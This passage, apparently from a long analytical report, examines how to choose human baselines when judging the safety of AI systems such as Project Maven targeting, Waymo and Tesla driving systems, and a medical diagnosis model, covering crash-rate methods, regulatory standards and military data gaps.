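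Civilians can also die when the software detects correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an incident during the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, in which Maven spotted a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was right, people mistook a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected for a threat.

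Shabibi also reported that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because looser rules for strikes could have led to more deaths with or without AI. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had stopped requiring near certainty that strikes in parts of Somalia would not harm noncombatants.

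On 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reported that the target coordinates were based on outdated intelligence. Satellite images had shown a play area at the site as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder reported that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note went unseen because military computer systems weren't connected.

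Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the error to people. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics of the wider campaign blamed overreliance on AI for civilian deaths. The Pentagon had not formally released its findings by early July (Associated Press, 2026), so the Minab strike isn't yet evidence for or against AI. An autonomous weapon given the old coordinates could also have hit the school. But software that compared old images with new ones, another of Lewis and Ilachinski's proposals, might have prevented the strike.

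AI also increases the number of strikes an army can make. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven Smart System, the platform Palantir built for Project Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. If commanders make ten times as many strikes, civilian deaths per strike must fall by 90% to keep the total the same.

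## Which humans to compare with

An analyst who has decided whether to count crimes or deaths still has to decide whose. There are six main candidates for the comparison group:

- the average person doing the task, which for driving includes people who are drunk or half asleep
- the average without drunk, tired or reckless people
- the careful and competent person, a legal standard that describes how someone ought to do the task
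- the best available expert, such as a driving examiner
- a person with modern equipment, such as the driver of a new car with automatic braking
- the person the machine would actually replace, such as a taxi driver

The same machine can be safer than one of these groups and more dangerous than another.

### The average and the dangerous tenth

Suppose people drive 90% of their miles at an ordinary level of risk, counted as 1. They drive the other 10% drunk, exhausted or far too fast, at ten times that risk. The average risk is then

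0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

A machine with a risk of 1.5 is 21% safer than the average (1.5 ÷ 1.9 = 0.79). It is also 50% more dangerous than human driving is on nine miles out of ten. A company selling the machine could truthfully advertise the first figure and leave out the second. The machine isn't necessarily worse than 90% of drivers, though, because the same person may drive carefully all week and drunk on Saturday.

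The effect on crashes depends on which miles the machine takes over. If it replaces a random mixture, crashes on those miles fall by 21%. If it replaces only ordinary miles, they rise by 50%, and if it replaces only dangerous ones, they fall by 85%. Crashes stay the same if about 5.6% of the replaced miles are dangerous, because 1 + 9 × 0.056 is about 1.5. A driverless taxi that mostly collects people from bars could therefore reduce crashes by more than 21%, while the same car used by sober commuters could increase them.

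Removing the dangerous tenth lowers the human baseline from 1.9 to 1, and the machine then fails the comparison. People who favour removing them argue that a machine should not be credited for never driving drunk, since police checks and alcohol locks can also keep drunk people from driving. Opponents argue that drunk drivers are on the roads now, and replacing them with a machine would save lives. The right baseline depends on its use, and a forecast of deaths should include drunk drivers to the extent that the machine would replace them. A licensing authority should leave them out, because it would never license a learner for being slightly safer than an average that includes drunk drivers.

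The filtered average is hard to calculate because crash reports often record that a driver was drunk, but mileage statistics don't show how far people drove drunk. An analyst who removes the crashes from dangerous driving in the example but keeps all the miles gets a human rate of 0.9, when the true rate for ordinary driving is 1. That makes ordinary drivers look 10% safer than they are.

### Drivers of newer cars

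Tesla's claim that its supervised system is about seven times safer than the average driver mixes the effect of the software with differences between groups of drivers. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with the system switched on, compared with 0.7 million for a US benchmark. Compared with people driving Teslas by hand, the system covers about 1.7 times as many miles per major collision.

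By these figures, the hand-driven Teslas go about 3 million miles between major collisions (5.1 ÷ 1.7), more than four times the distance in the US benchmark. Most of the sevenfold advantage is therefore a difference between people driving Teslas by hand and the human drivers in the benchmark.

Even the 1.7 may make the software look safer than it is. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may do so on easier roads or in better weather. Partly for this reason, Nebot and Berrio Perez treat the figures as indicative. A person also supervises the system throughout, so its record reflects the car and driver together.

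The reinsurer Swiss Re similarly compared Waymo's liability insurance claims with those of all drivers and with those of people driving the latest generation of cars, and the result hardly changed between the two groups. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) gives the reductions in claims relative to the latest-generation group, and Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives them for both groups.

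| Human group | Reduction in property-damage claims | Reduction in injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of the latest generation of cars | 86% | 90% |

Both rows use the same Waymo record of nine property-damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, so the small difference between them comes entirely from the human baselines. It implies that drivers of the newest cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims than drivers in general (0.12 ÷ 0.14 = 0.86) and about 20% fewer injury claims (0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8). Both percentages are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

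Newer cars seem to make a modest difference in Swiss Re's data and a very large one in Tesla's. This may be partly because the two sources count different events. Swiss Re also adjusted its human figures by zip code, while hand-driven Teslas can differ from the US benchmark in their owners and the roads they use, as well as in the cars themselves. Much of Tesla's fourfold gap between human groups probably reflects who drives Teslas and where, not only the cars' equipment.

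Someone choosing between a self-driving car and an ordinary new one should compare the self-driving car with people driving new cars. A city estimating how driverless taxis would change its crash figures next year should compare the taxis with people driving the cars now on its streets, including the old ones. Both would need recent data on the machine because, as Jang points out, the driving population changes slowly, while each software release can change a machine's risk overnight.

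### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

British law already uses "careful and competent" as its benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The second aim compares the vehicles with a different group, the people they would replace.

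The Law Commissions, official bodies that propose legal reforms, had considered three standards before the Act:

1. matching a careful and competent driver
2. matching a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
3. doing better overall than the average driver

The people consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use. One proposed standard, comparison with drivers who never cause an accident, is much stricter than it sounds. Those drivers have an at-fault crash rate of zero, so a fleet of automated vehicles would fall short after its first at-fault crash.

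In June 2026 the government opened a consultation on draft safety principles, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), and proposed the "careful and competent" standard. Some earlier respondents had called this standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired, but the department argued that nobody had defined a higher one and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could save lives. The government laid the consultation before both Houses of Parliament, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

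The department says, very likely correctly, that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. But the main evidence it cites for the safety of automated vehicles is Waymo's record against average drivers. A machine can be safer than the average driver without matching a careful and competent one, as the machine with a risk of 1.5 is.

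The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to produce enough data, police records are unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. Officials would instead check how well the vehicle maintains control, responds to hazards, follows traffic rules, interacts with other road users, and adapts to road conditions.

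The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. A short driving test supports that kind of inference fairly well for people, because an examiner can assume that a learner who copes with a busy roundabout will also recognise a child in a dinosaur costume. A machine could pass the same test and fail to recognise the child. The Act partly covers this risk by requiring the government to report every year on how the whole fleet performs.

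The tenth draft principle says that any human data used in a comparison should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The resulting average excludes drivers who are dangerous in those ways, but it may still include incompetent ones, since someone can be sober, attentive and law-abiding and still misjudge the speed of an oncoming lorry.

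The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a much more demanding definition for automated lane-keeping systems, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to qualify for training as a driving examiner. That is close to the expert on the list of candidates. Two regulators could therefore use the same phrase and reach different conclusions about the same car.

### From a phrase to reaction times

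Engineers have to define "careful and competent" in numbers to use it in a simulation. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along motorways and similar roads. It includes two mathematical models of a driver. Regulators can use them to decide which emergencies a careful and competent human could have escaped, and therefore which ones the system must escape too.

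In one of these emergencies, a slower car cuts in from the next lane. The first model responds in four steps:

1. It notices the other car once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds.
4. It builds up over 0.6 seconds to hard braking of 0.774g, which slows the car by about 7.6 metres per second every second.

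Suppose the automated car is travelling at 108 km/h and the car cutting in is travelling at 72 km/h, so the gap between them closes at 10 metres per second. The modelled driver takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, which uses up 11.5 metres, and the gap shrinks by about 9.5 metres more before the speeds match. The modelled driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when noticing the other car. If the gap is 25 metres, the modelled driver avoids a crash, so the automated system must too. If the gap is 15 metres, the modelled driver crashes, and a regulator can treat the collision as one that a careful human could not have prevented.

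The result depends heavily on the reaction time. A model driver who reacted half a second faster would need only 16 metres. Automated systems would then have to avoid many crashes that the slower driver could not, even though the standard would still be called "competent and careful".

The regulation requires a system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid, even if the model would crash. Under the regulation, machines are expected to prevent some crashes that people could not.

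The second model is meant to imitate a driver who anticipates trouble. It predicts where the other car is heading and brakes gently at first, then harder if a crash is imminent.

### How the model drivers compare with real ones

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a driver had braked for someone cutting in. The events came from an American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. The researchers rebuilt them in a simulator, removed the human's braking and let each model take over. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

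| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Median timing compared with the human | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly. Real drivers respond faster when a situation is more urgent, but this model always takes 1.15 seconds. The second model braked too readily. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

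The human drivers had no crashes partly because the researchers had selected near-crashes. This explains little of the difference, since only 3 of the 685 events they started from were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers think they were average drivers or slightly worse. But the sample leaves out drivers marked as distracted in the study and those who avoided a crash by steering. It also covers only one type of emergency.

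Using a model that reacts too slowly is the more dangerous mistake, because a regulator could approve a system that crashes where ordinary young Americans did not. A model that is too cautious can hold the system to a higher standard than regulators announced. It may slow down well before the emergency, for a small wobble that a competent person would ignore, and so avoid a crash that no human could.

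Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, propose replacing these hand-written rules with a model trained on real traffic filmed from drones. It could show, for example, whether a machine brakes harder than 95% of people do in the same situation. This would improve on a single invented driver, but it would still describe how people drive rather than how they should, so a regulator would have to decide which percentile counts as careful. The researchers have collected more than 7.5 million vehicle and pedestrian paths but have so far only outlined the model.

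A broader UN regulation, covering automated driving in general, would give manufacturers a lot of freedom over the comparison. UN News (2026) reported that vehicles would have to match or exceed a competent human driver. A UN body approved the text on 24 June 2026, and *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gave January 2027 as its starting date. Countries can still block it if more than a fifth of them object within six months of 30 July, according to a formal notice (United Nations, 2026).

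Proposed guidance for this regulation treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, using a model driver, a list of behaviours or a combination, and no approach would be preferred. This avoids writing another faulty model into law, but each company would propose its own human baseline, so regulators will need to ask how the result changes with a different one.

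### Comparing the new system with the old one

Some rules compare a new system with whatever it replaces rather than with an ideal person. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government advised that automated driving should be licensed only if it promised less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. It did not specify which drivers to compare with, which events to count or how large the reduction must be. Under that rule alone, the machine with a risk of 1.5 would qualify if it replaced average driving but not if it replaced only ordinary driving.

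French railway engineers have a similar rule called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", which requires a new railway system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. A European railway safety standard, EN 50126, describes it as one of several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The comparison covers the whole system, including the signals, track and maintenance as well as the driver. If automatic trains braked more reliably than human drivers but failed to detect people on the line more often, engineers would add up the harm from both kinds of failure.

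Adding up deaths across all road users can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Driverless cars that saved ten passengers but killed five more cyclists would still reduce deaths overall. Britain's draft principles, under which developers should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users, would restrict such trade-offs.

The best comparison group for forecasting harm is the people the machine would replace, but they can be hard to identify. Jang mentions an earlier study of crash rates in San Francisco that compared driverless cars with Uber drivers. Uber drivers are a more plausible comparison group for driverless taxis than all motorists, since they do similar work in the same city. But some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, and for their journeys the right baseline is the bus.

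### Doctors without their tools

Even with a suitable human group, a comparison can go wrong if the test stops people from working as they normally do. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 Microsoft study, tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system asked questions and ordered tests step by step, and its best version diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one practising American and British doctors averaged 20%.

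The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books, search engines or AI tools. Banning search engines was partly justified, because the answers were already in print and a doctor might have found them. But a doctor who is puzzled by an illness normally looks things up and asks someone. The doctors were also generalists, and outside the test they would have referred many of these patients to specialists.

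The study is good evidence that the system beats an unaided generalist on very hard cases. It can't show that patients would get better diagnoses if a hospital replaced its doctors, because the hospital's doctors have libraries, specialists and, increasingly, AI. To find that out, researchers would have to let the doctors use everything they have at work except the published answers.

An expert baseline can be unfair in the opposite direction. Suppose a system diagnoses rare diseases better than a village doctor but worse than the country's leading specialist. If a regulator required it to beat the specialist, the villagers would be left with the village doctor, because the specialist can't see everyone. Requiring self-driving cars to beat Dutch driving examiners, who are presumably excellent drivers, would create the same problem, because the examiners can't drive everyone.

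### The equivalent choices for soldiers

Each of the six groups has a military version, and most are harder to measure than their civilian counterparts.

| Comparison group | Military version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average | All troops in the war | Includes clerks who rarely meet a civilian |
| Average without the impaired or reckless | Rested, calm troops under good leaders | Few armies could fight a war with only these |
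| Careful and competent | The "reasonable military commander" whom lawyers imagine when they judge an attack | Has no record of violations |
| Best expert | Special forces | Skill in combat doesn't guarantee restraint |
| Modern equipment | Soldiers with better sensors, or operators at a safe distance | Little public data |
| The person replaced | Whoever carries out the mission now | Changes with every mission |

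Excluding impaired people from the human average is more questionable for soldiers than for drivers. A tired driver can stop and rest, and the law can keep a drunk one off the road. Soldiers in heavy fighting are often exhausted and afraid, and their army has nobody to send instead. If robots are compared with real platoons, the baseline should include the platoons' fear and exhaustion. But an army can control some causes of misconduct, such as bad leadership or a lack of ethics training. The brigade that Warner and colleagues studied reported much less misconduct after an ethics training session of at most 90 minutes, so trained troops are a fairer comparison than untrained ones.

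Comparing a robot with "the best" soldiers requires defining what they are best at. Special forces are among the most highly trained soldiers in any army, but the Brereton inquiry linked Australian special forces to 39 unlawful killings. A robot that matched them at hitting targets might still need a different group as its standard for sparing prisoners.

Differences in equipment cause the same problem as in the diagnosis study. If an army compares a robot that has wall-penetrating radar with soldiers who have only a torch, the result is weak evidence of whether the robot makes better decisions. Giving both the same radar would isolate the effect of autonomy. An army choosing what to buy should also test a third option, a vehicle with the same radar that a person operates remotely and that fires only when that person decides.

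The most useful baseline for predicting civilian deaths is what the army would otherwise do, including any improvements it could realistically make. A robot at a checkpoint might replace a frightened platoon, and one that hunts radars might replace a missile that is no better at telling a school from an air-defence site. A machine that selects targets might replace an officer who approves each one in twenty seconds. Doing better than that officer would reduce harm, but a lawyer would still ask what a reasonable commander would have done with more time. If the government would not have attacked at all without the autonomous weapon, the baseline for that attack is zero deaths.

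## Matching conditions and counting the same events

Driverless cars are the best example of how to build a fair comparison, because police record human drivers' crashes, companies must report their driverless cars' crashes, and Waymo publishes its mileage. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted crashes serious enough for people to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

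If the researchers had counted every driverless crash on a public road that Waymo reported to the government, the same cars would have had 7.4 crashes per million miles and looked 83% more dangerous than human drivers.

### The same cities, roads and years

For the human baseline, Teoh and colleagues used state databases of police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates. They included each city only for years when Waymo drove there without a person at the wheel: Phoenix from 2021 (when the federal crash reports begin), San Francisco from 2022, Los Angeles from 2023 and Austin in 2024.

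Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so the researchers removed freeway crashes, about 22% of the human total, from the human data. They also removed freeway miles, because keeping them would have made people look safer than they were.

Adding the cities together also distorts the result slightly, because Waymo drove about a third of its miles in San Francisco, where human drivers had the lowest crash rate of the four. If people had driven the same miles in each city and crashed at that city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

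Other conditions match less well. The human data include trucks and motorcycles, though passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban driving. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, but the researchers couldn't adjust for this because they lacked mileage for each speed limit.

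### An event that both sides record

NHTSA, the federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, under a rule called the Standing General Order. Until June 2025 the rule covered even trivial contact. For example, one company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

People usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, which was $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even those crashes, sometimes to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to IIHS's study summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

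The researchers therefore reduced the companies' reports to the kind of crash that appears in police records:

1. They merged duplicate reports, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed incidents that were off public roads, that happened while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes. Two more had no usable description, which left 736.
3. They read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side.

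At least two of the three researchers had to agree on whether a crash counted, and they discussed the cases where they disagreed. A crash that set off an airbag always counted. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, the crash probably didn't count. A tow alone wasn't enough, because a light knock can damage a sensor and disable a driverless car.

They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as reportable. Of the resulting 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

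These judgements are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have to be wrong about 139 of the 308 driverless crashes they dismissed.

Some of the reports mention police involvement, which allows a rough check. Across all companies, 16% of the dismissed crashes involved police. If the same share applies to Waymo, and all of those crashes should have counted, its rate would still be 44% below the human rate. Counting only the definite cases would put it 88% below. The 68% figure therefore depends heavily on judgement, but Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate in all three calculations.

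A further weakness is that the companies write the descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which uses the same federal reports, looks at 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form. In at least 237 of them, the description didn't mention the police.

### Results by city

| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
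|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result provides almost no evidence about safety because it rests on only two Waymo crashes. People driving the same distance would have had about 1.9. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

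Arizona's low damage threshold puts more minor human crashes into the police records, which makes Waymo look better in Phoenix. But the threshold doesn't apply to injury crashes, and Waymo had 82% fewer of those per mile than human drivers in Phoenix.

The mileage estimates may also contain errors. Between 2023 and 2024, estimated human driving fell by 18% in Phoenix and rose by 29% around San Francisco, which is hard to believe. Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in state reporting, but their checks suggested the problem made little difference to the conclusions.

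### Two ways to correct for unreported crashes

The IIHS researchers dealt with under-reporting by removing crashes from the machine's record. Waymo instead adds crashes to the human record, which raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.51 | 81% |
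| Waymo, up to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rates are more than twice the IIHS rates for both Waymo cars and human drivers, yet the reductions are nearly the same. This agreement is reassuring because the two corrections depend on different assumptions. But the IIHS figure is based on only 14 injury crashes. In seven more Waymo crashes, the report didn't make clear how badly anyone was hurt. If all seven injured someone and none of the equivalent human crashes did, the reduction would be 72%.

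Waymo's correction may also be wrong for individual cities, because it relies on a national estimate of under-reporting and drivers in some cities may report more of their crashes than drivers in others. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or for crashes that set off an airbag, because nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported. Its cars had 82% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. This is probably the most reliable of Waymo's results, since it doesn't depend on an estimate of missing reports and it is clear whether an airbag went off.

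### Where the city ends

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, its largest reduction in any city, while IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes there. The gap is partly because the two figures count different events. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a 76% reduction, which is still smaller than Waymo's.

Most of the rest comes from the human baseline. Removing the under-reporting correction from Waymo's human rates makes them comparable with the IIHS ones:

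| Human injury crashes per million miles, as recorded by police | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 4.56 |

The IIHS and Waymo human baselines are almost the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high in San Francisco. IIHS used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places around the bay, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco itself. Waymo starts with county data and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crash rates are generally higher in dense neighbourhoods, so this weighting raises the human baseline.

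Waymo's method better matches the streets its cars use, so IIHS probably understated the advantage in San Francisco. But Waymo benefits from a high human baseline, so it matters how much the weighting changes the result. If the IIHS rate for the wider area replaced Waymo's, with the same correction for under-reporting, Waymo's 90% reduction would become about 64%, which is still large.

### Who did the studies

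Waymo's researchers published the method behind the company's figures in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

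The company now applies the method to 271.3 million miles on its website, and the pattern is similar. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

The extra mileage makes it easier to compare rarer crashes. IIHS counted three crashes between Waymo's cars and cyclists, compared with about 2.5 expected for human drivers, so it could not tell which was safer. In Waymo's longer record, its cars injured cyclists in 9 crashes, compared with 65 expected for human drivers.

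The IIHS study is a useful outside check because Waymo did not choose which crashes counted. But it isn't fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and crash descriptions. Two of its three authors also worked with Waymo researchers on writing the RAVE checklist, a set of recommendations for such studies. A stronger check would need mileage audited by a regulator.

### Counting vehicles and crashes

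A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

A company's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so the right human figure for comparison is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet has a rate of 2.5. It is 24% safer than human drivers, but an analyst who compared it with the human figure of 1.9 crashes per million miles would conclude that it was 32% more dangerous. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually give the number of crashes rather than crashed vehicles.

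IIHS and Waymo both count vehicles. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or nothing touched it, since police databases don't count such vehicles either.

### Whether fault matters

Both studies count every qualifying crash, whoever caused it. The IIHS researchers thought that Waymo's driverless cars were the main contributor to 5 of their 64 crashes, and possibly to 5 more. The human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles includes crashes in which the driver was blameless, so it would be unfair to compare it with the rate for those ten Waymo crashes alone, which is 0.2, or 95% lower. To compare fault fairly, someone would have to judge about 900,000 human crashes in the same way.

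Counting every crash also matters because a car that brakes abruptly may cause other drivers to hit it from behind, and a study of fault might blame only those drivers. Waymo's cars don't seem to be hit more often this way. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, although with 13 such crashes, chance could explain the difference. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do.

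Driverless cars often travel empty, which also complicates injury figures. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Someone forecasting injuries can count this as a benefit, as long as the empty trips don't add traffic, but it doesn't show that the car drives better. The airbag figures avoid the problem because airbags in Waymo's cars go off whether or not anyone is inside.

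### Comparing types of crash

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data. It takes human drivers' crashes from a national sample of police records. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the crash descriptions in place of human researchers. On crashes selected to resemble the IIHS sample, the model classified 26.8% as reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%.

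Its results agree with the rate studies in several ways:

- Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, made up between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. The IIHS rates imply about 0.47, because Waymo's single-vehicle crashes fell by 85% while its crashes overall fell by 68% (0.15 ÷ 0.32).
- In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars did the hitting about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. The IIHS counts were 2 and 13, or about one to six.
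- Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path were also less common among driverless cars, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. This fits Waymo's large reduction at intersections.

The agreement between these results and the IIHS ones is weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from many of the same crash reports. The AI model's classifications also matched the crash type on the federal form only 74% of the time, and they tended to reflect the companies' point of view. Of the 26 crashes where the damage showed that the automated car had hit something, the model classified only seven that way. The rear-end result therefore uses the form's data on where the cars were damaged. The finding on turning crashes has no such check and is the least certain of the three.

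The comparison also shows that "towed" can describe different events for automated and human-driven cars. Companies tow their automated cars after minor damage that an ordinary driver would ignore. When a tow of either vehicle was enough for a crash to count as serious, automated cars seemed to have ten times the human share of reversing crashes. The excess disappeared when only a tow of the other vehicle counted.

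The paper also measures the effect of empty cars, which the IIHS researchers described but did not adjust for. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

The mix of crash types doesn't show who crashes less often, because a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

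### Companies without mileage

The 159 reportable crashes in the IIHS study included 89 for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for other companies. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the others publish little or no mileage data and federal rules don't require them to.

Even a low number of crashes can't be compared with the human crash rate without mileage. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, people have 10 crashes in about 2.5 million miles. Zoox's cars, which also had 10 crashes, crashed less often than people only if they drove further than that, and the crash reports don't show whether they did.

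Regulators can solve this by collecting mileage themselves. California required some of the early figures, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses them to compare Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require mileage from all companies, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some of the rules take effect in stages.

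Teoh and colleagues want a national requirement to report mileage by month and place, with separate figures for cars that have a human supervisor. So far the federal government has changed only the rules for crash reports. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report the most trivial damage, so their reports are now closer to police records. Analysts should be careful with trends that cross that date, because the number of reports could fall without any improvement in safety.

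### Why disengagements mislead

For years, the main public figures on self-driving cars in California were counts of disengagements, occasions when a test driver takes over from the software. News stories often ranked companies by miles driven between disengagements. The disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

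A disengagement can happen without a crash or even a mistake by the system. A cautious company that tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy near a school would report more disengagements than a reckless one that tells them to wait until the last second, but it would probably have fewer crashes. A company could also report fewer disengagements by testing on empty suburban roads.

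The disengagement reports also cover testing on California's public roads but not testing in other states or commercial service under the state's deployment permits, so a company could drop out of the figures just as its cars started carrying the public. Nobody takes over when an ordinary driver makes a mistake, so disengagements have no human equivalent and can't be used to calculate a rate ratio against any human baseline.

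California's new rules end disengagement reports, which the state's DMV now says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had lobbied against expanding the reports, but its criticism of them was fair. Companies must now report failures that stop the software from driving reliably, driverless cars that get stuck, and some hard braking during tests.

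Police can also issue notices to companies when their cars break traffic law. These notices could be used to count violations, which Waymo's crash figures don't include. But comparing them with human traffic tickets would raise the reporting problem again, because an officer may be more likely to notice a driverless car, or less sure what to do about one.

### What the method would need for soldiers

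An analyst comparing an armed robot with soldiers in this way would need four kinds of data. The Iraq surveys and the Pentagon's files supply only part of that data.

- **Encounters with civilians**, which would replace miles as the measure of exposure. The Army recorded how long soldiers had been in Iraq and how many hours they spent off base, but not how many houses they searched or civilians they met. No published count seems to exist.
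- **Threat level**, so that a robot on a quiet street isn't compared with a platoon under fire. This exists in part. The surveys counted 33 types of combat experience, but over a whole tour, so they don't show how much danger a soldier was in when he broke a rule.
- **Mission**, such as guarding a checkpoint or clearing a room. The surveys separate fighting companies from support companies but don't record individual missions. The Pentagon's files describe particular air strikes in detail, but only those that someone had reported for harming civilians.
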